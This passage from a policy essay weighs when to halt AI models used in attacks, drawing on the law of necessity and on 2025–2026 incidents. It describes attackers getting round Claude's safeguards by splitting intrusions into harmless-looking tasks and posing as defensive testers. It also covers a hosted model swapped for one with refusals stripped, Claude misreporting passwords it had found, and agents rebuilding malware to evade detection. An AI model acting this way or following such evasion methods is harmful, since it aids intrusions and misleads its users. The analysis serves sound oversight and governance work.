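Automatic expiry also limits what anyone can gain from a false alarm. A US circuit breaker at the first threshold ends after 15 minutes without anyone having to admit a mistake. But expiry can fail if nothing changes during the halt, as on both days in China. An attacker can also wait for a halt to expire, or provoke a new one every morning. A second halt from the same signal should therefore go to more senior people, who can repair or replace the signal. Ignoring the second alarm would help an attacker who set off the first so that people would dismiss the next.

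Agreeing on clear definitions before an emergency would make triggers less vague. After the June halt, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for bypasses and a shared plan for responding to them. Bove describes this as a proposed industry framework, and the companies would be grading their own products. Even so, a government that had to name a level on a published scale would find it harder to treat a minor finding as grounds for a recall.

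Review after a halt comes too late to help the model's customers. The AI Kill Switch Act lets companies appeal, but a halt as long as June's could be over before a court ruled. Review is more useful for the next incident, because it can reveal that somebody keeps provoking the same signal or that an official keeps finding emergencies at one company. Reviewers should examine dismissed alerts as well as halts. Reviewers who counted only needless halts would have found nothing wrong with the June 27 decision at OpenAI to let the run continue.

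## Whether to halt AI when a human attacker is behind the harm

Suppose that at ten o'clock someone in the hospital case finds a ransom note, and engineers confirm that a gang has been directing the maintenance agents through stolen accounts. Everyone now knows the cause, but the agents are still issuing commands and the hospitals are still turning ambulances away. Officials who would have halted malfunctioning agents at once may disagree about whether to halt these.

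Some will say that a human attack is a matter for the police, the armed forces and the company that manages the accounts. The police can arrest the gang's members, and a court can punish them. Shutting the model down would punish its other customers for somebody else's crime. Nobody turns off the telephone network because kidnappers use it to demand a ransom. Criminals will also use AI more and more, so a government that could halt a model whenever a criminal misused it would always have an excuse to halt one.

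Others will reply that a halt takes away the means of doing harm and isn't a punishment, much as a bank blocks a stolen card before it knows who stole it. The patients can't wait for an arrest, and if stopping the agents would let the hospitals reopen, the gang's guilt is no reason to leave the agents running.

Closing an account is itself a narrow halt, so anyone who favours account bans already accepts halting some use of AI because of a human attacker. The two sides disagree about wider halts, which also stop AI use by people who have nothing to do with the attack.

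### Blame and danger in international law

International law distinguishes precisely between a response to blame and a response to danger. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) lists several circumstances in which a state may do something that would normally break international law. Two of them, countermeasures and necessity, treat blame in opposite ways.

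A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to make another state stop wronging it. If a foreign government were behind the hospital attack, the United States might break into that government's networks. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) explains that the injured state must first be able to attribute the attack to the other state and show that the attack breached a legal obligation. The response must also be roughly proportionate to the injury, even if only a harsher one would end the attack. These limits make sense because a countermeasure puts pressure on a particular state, and if the United States picked the wrong government, it would be attacking an innocent one.

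Necessity is a defence for a state that breaks an obligation to escape a serious danger. Under Article 25, a state can rely on it only if:

- the act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril"
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community
- the obligation itself does not exclude the defence
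- the state has not contributed to the situation.

A state that pleads necessity must not have helped to cause the danger, but it doesn't have to show who else did. In 1967 the oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. Its oil threatened the beaches whoever was to blame for the grounding, and after other attempts to contain it had failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn what was left on board. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) recounts that neither the owner nor any other government protested. Britain gave no legal justification, but the case has become a standard illustration of necessity.

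*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a handbook in which an international group of experts restated the law on cyber operations, applies the same idea to computers. Its Rule 26 allows a state to act on necessity against a grave and imminent peril, "whether cyber in nature or not". According to the manual, necessity may be a state's only lawful option when it can't use self-defence or countermeasures, for example because nobody can attribute the attack to a state. The experts disagreed on whether necessity ever permits the use of force.

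Some governments have taken a similar position. *Plea of necessity*, a collection of governments' official positions compiled by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, includes a Dutch statement that a state need not determine the precise origin of the damage before acting. Germany agrees, but adds that states "should always make efforts to clarify attribution". The German position resembles a policy of halting AI first and investigating afterwards.

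A state that pleads necessity needs less evidence of blame but must meet stricter conditions on its response, because that response can injure a state that did nothing wrong. Schaller warns that governments could use the defence as a pretext for interfering with foreign networks, and in 2017 knew of no case in which a state had invoked it against a cyber incident. The defence has also rarely succeeded in court. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) shows that tribunals have read the "only way" requirement so strictly that a state can hardly ever meet it. One tribunal rejected Argentina's use of the defence, reasoning that there are always many ways to address an economic crisis.

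A wide halt of an AI model has much more in common with necessity than with a countermeasure. It falls mainly on customers and a developer who may be blameless, and its purpose is to end a danger. Officials therefore shouldn't have to prove who is to blame, but they should have to meet demanding conditions of another kind. Fining the developer or retaliating against a foreign government is different, and does require attribution. (The comparison is only an analogy. These rules govern how states treat each other, and would not authorise an American official to suspend an American company's model.)

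### Four tests for a halt

The conditions on necessity suggest four tests for a halt when a human attacker is responsible.

Halting AI helps against a human attacker only if the attack depends on a system that the halt can reach. If a gang extorting a hospital only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in its ransom note, suspending the chatbot would protect nobody. If the gang is deleting records through the hospital's AI agents, stopping those agents removes its means of deleting records.

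Before an official halts an AI system, narrower steps such as closing accounts, revoking passwords and shutting agents out of a network must have failed or be too slow. This is a looser version of the "only way" condition. Lahmann argues that a state must try purely defensive measures first, such as disconnecting part of its own network, even if they cost more than striking back. But someone looking back on an emergency can nearly always think of a milder measure that might have worked. Lahmann therefore proposes that states prepare plans that move from less to more intrusive steps, and that courts give a state that followed such a plan the benefit of the doubt. An official who halts an AI system should likewise have to justify the decision only by what people could reasonably know at the time.

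Officials should also ask for help before they impose anything. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that most of the Tallinn experts thought a state cannot plead necessity if another state offers a lawful alternative. If a provider can find and close the gang's accounts within the hour, the government has no good reason to order it to withdraw the model.

**Substitutes.** A halt is justified only if the attacker can't easily switch to another model, including an open-weight model on the attacker's own computers. This condition corresponds to the act's chance of success in the law of necessity. Arimatsu and Schmitt find no settled threshold for that chance. They think a state needs more than "some prospect of success" but not certainty, and should do what a reasonable state would do.

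The calculation can include the time an attacker needs to switch to another model. In the earlier invented example, the harm is $20 million an hour, the halt costs $2 million an hour, and stopping and restarting costs $10 million. While the attacker has no working model, each hour of the halt saves a net $18 million, so the halt pays for itself if switching takes more than about 33 minutes. If stopping and restarting costs $100 million, switching must take more than five and a half hours. Once the attack resumes with another model, officials should lift the halt because it only costs money.

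Halting AI to slow a human attacker helps only if delaying the harm prevents some of it. Delay does prevent harm when an attack closes hospitals, because every hour they stay open is an hour of treatment that patients would have lost. But a thief who wants one database can take it a day later, unless the defenders use that day to change the passwords.

A halt must prevent more harm than it does to other users. International law is stricter in one respect. A state cannot plead necessity if its response would seriously impair another state's essential interests, however great the danger to itself. Schaller doubts that states have clearly accepted this limit as customary law. A simple comparison of harms would let an official close one hospital to save two. A government that finds this unacceptable could adopt a similar limit and keep essential services running in a restricted mode during any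 wide halt.

These tests should not include Article 25's condition that a state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the danger. The Tallinn experts thought that merely failing to protect a network did not rule out necessity, while Lahmann sees no reason to ignore poor security. A hospital's failure to update its software might affect who pays afterwards, but refusing to halt an AI attack for that reason would make patients suffer for the hospital's neglect.

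In the hospital case, the engineers should close the stolen accounts first. If the gang keeps getting back in, they should stop the agents on the affected networks. A halt this narrow easily passes the tests of reach and balance. The gang could still buy another model, but that matters less because the gang would have to find another way into the hospitals. Withdrawing the model from the whole country would add little protection and do far more harm.

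### How much AI adds to an attack

A halt can remove only the help AI gives the attacker, and two RAND studies from 2026 suggest that this help has grown quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisits hacking challenges that RAND had earlier given to human participants. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. The participants had up to eight hours and could use leading chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and even people with technical training almost never solved the harder challenges.

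The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

That is a striking change in less than a year, but the study does not show how much of it came from the models and how much from the way they were used, since both had changed. The targets were also passive, whereas a real hospital may have staff who notice the intrusion and respond, possibly with AI of their own. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders.

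Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, considers cyberattacks by governments. They have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have mostly used them for limited, tactical purposes. They struggled to predict the effects, work within secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts for sophisticated large-scale attacks. Sulmeyer argues that AI agents will mainly relieve the shortage of experts. If so, attacks on many hospitals at once will become more feasible, and a halt that works will prevent more harm.

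Halting an AI agent is most effective against the least skilled attackers, provided they can't get another agent. A novice who relies on the agent for everything can't continue the attack without it, whereas a state's hackers lose speed and scale but can go back to working by hand.

Switching agents may be easy even in the middle of an attack. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. An attacker who loses one model may therefore not have to start over with the next. The researchers note that this would also complicate attribution.

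### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the best-documented case of a human attacker relying heavily on AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

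The attackers built a system around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests.

By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent between one and four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. (Claude also claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.)

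People directed the campaign throughout, so a trigger that required an AI to act on its own would not have fired. But stopping Claude would have removed most of the campaign's labour.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying victims and working with the authorities. It also improved its detection of misuse. It did not report withdrawing Claude from other users, and the four tests suggest that keeping it available to them was right.

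A halt could have reached this campaign, because the attackers were using a model on Anthropic's own service. But neither a halt nor a ban would have removed the access they had already gained. In one intrusion, Claude created a hidden user account in the victim's database, and there was evidence that the attackers passed their access on to other teams.

Account bans seem to have worked, but slowly. Extracting and sorting one database took Claude two to six hours, so an account that stayed active for all ten days would have had time for more than thirty such extractions in a row. How much the attackers took in those ten days isn't public. Anthropic could have considered a step between banning known accounts and halting the model, such as pausing every session that was scanning outside networks at several operations a second until someone had checked it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require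 companies to be able to do this, since the text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers suspending access for a "use pattern" as well as for an account or user. Such a pause would also have stopped some honest security testers, but not the millions of people using Claude for other things.

A wider halt would be ineffective and disproportionate. The attackers relied mostly on open-source hacking tools and an open standard for connecting models to them, so they could have switched to another model. That model might have worked less well in 2025, but Anthropic itself thought the case probably reflected how other leading models behaved. A few intrusions, however serious, would also hardly justify cutting off every Claude customer for ten days.

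### What companies and governments halted in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. Several criminals, suspected by Anthropic of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, broke into companies and threatened to publish their data. Anthropic says it also strengthened its safeguards in each case and shared intelligence where appropriate.

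These cases show how hard it can be to rely on account bans. One of the criminals stole a company's AI service key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Banning that account would also cut off its rightful owner, and the thief could look for another key. Attacks can also be very quick. In one, the intruders used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next morning would be too late for that victim, though it would protect the next one.

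But a wider halt would not necessarily have been faster. Monitoring failed to detect the misuse for three weeks, and the provider could not have halted the model in response until someone noticed. Once the provider knows about the stolen key, cancelling it is quicker and less harmful than stopping the model.

OpenAI reacted differently to the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved no human attacker. It paused some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The difference makes sense. If a model attacks somebody because of what it learned in training, every copy may have the same fault, and closing one account leaves the other copies running. But when a gang directs a model to attack, the copies serving other customers are usually no more dangerous than before. Knowing the cause therefore helps decide how much to halt, even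 when it doesn't affect whether the responsible agent should stop.

The exception is when a gang has bypassed a model's safeguards with a method anyone could copy. The US government's June order against Anthropic was based on a similar worry, but officials knew of no attack to stop, and Anthropic said attackers had substitutes they could use.

Substitutes have become easier to find. Anthropic notes that anyone can now download attack frameworks that reproduce much of what the 2025 group built. Attackers can also take over other people's models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports on an AI agent that seizes exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. No large provider can close an account in that case, because shutting the model off is up to the victim, who may not know that anything is wrong.

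### Stolen weights, insiders and abandoned agents

Three other situations are harder than the espionage campaign. The table applies the four tests to all of them. A "wide halt" is one that stops a whole model or provider.

| Case | Can a halt reach the system? | Would narrower steps work? | Could the attacker switch? | Would a wide halt do more good than harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 espionage campaign | Yes | Mostly, but over ten days | Probably | No |
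| Stolen model weights | Not the thief's copy | Only by blocking the theft in time | The thief already has a private copy | No |
| An insider controlling a provider's systems | Yes, if somebody else has a switch | Not while the insider can reverse them | Perhaps, but without the provider's customers | Often |
| Agents whose operator has gone | Yes, if a provider hosts the model | Usually | Only if the operator prepared a fallback | Seldom |

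**Stolen weights.** A thief who has copied a model's weights can run the model without its developer. Halting the original would cut off paying customers and leave the thief's copy running. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help much, because it covers large providers, not a thief running a private copy.

The best time to stop a theft of model weights is during the transfer. Blocking the transfer is a very narrow halt that harms almost nobody, and it may be the last halt that works. The Tallinn experts similarly accepted that a danger can count as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. Schaller thinks this reasoning is easy to abuse because it lets states act long before any harm occurs. That objection is much weaker against cutting one connection than against attacking a foreign network.

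After the theft, somebody would have to find the computers running the copy. If the thief rents them, the company that owns them can switch them off. If they are abroad and the government there won't help, the law of necessity may apply. Lahmann imagines malware that is about to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline. Specialists trace the malware to a server near Moscow but can't identify the server's owner. Norway might lawfully destroy the server without showing that Russia was responsible, provided that Norway's own defensive measures would not be enough and that it had notified Russia, unless notification was clearly futile. A state could make the same argument for destroying a server that is running a stolen model in the middle of an attack, although this would not stop copies running elsewhere.

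Closing accounts does not stop an attacker who can reopen them. An employee or intruder who controls a provider's systems could do this, and could also change the model that every customer receives. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes such an incident at Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models. In November an unauthorised party, not necessarily an insider, replaced one of its hosted models with a version modified to remove its refusals. The company found that the replacement scored the same as the original on two capability tests, so customers checking only the quality of its answers would not have noticed the change.

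The case for a wide halt against a human attacker is strongest when the attacker controls the system that customers are using, because stopping it protects them as well as everyone else. In the Prime Intellect case, taking one model offline would have been enough. If the insider controlled the whole provider, stopping everything the provider runs might be necessary.

An insider behind an attack may also control the off switch, so someone beyond the insider's reach, such as the company that owns the data centre, must be able to cut the system off. Before restarting it, the provider should check that the deployed weights match a trusted copy and replace the credentials the insider used.

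**Agents without an operator.** If the police arrest the gang's only technical member, the agents could carry on without them. Some attackers' agents already need little attention. The Russian group in Anthropic's account had agents that checked whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The agents in the 2025 campaign were less independent and would presumably have stopped within hours, when they next needed a person's approval.

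Arrest and deterrence can do nothing more to stop agents like these, so the argument for leaving human attacks to the police no longer applies. A halt becomes more effective, because no person is left to open a new account or find another model. If the agents use a hosted model, closing their account should be enough, unless the operator left them spare keys. If they run on hijacked computers, withdrawing a commercial model won't help, and the owners will have to clean those machines one by one.

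An attribution-dependent trigger would treat these agents inconsistently. It would not be met while the operator was at the keyboard, because a human was directing the attack. It might be met after the arrest, even though the agents would be sending the same commands to the same hospitals.
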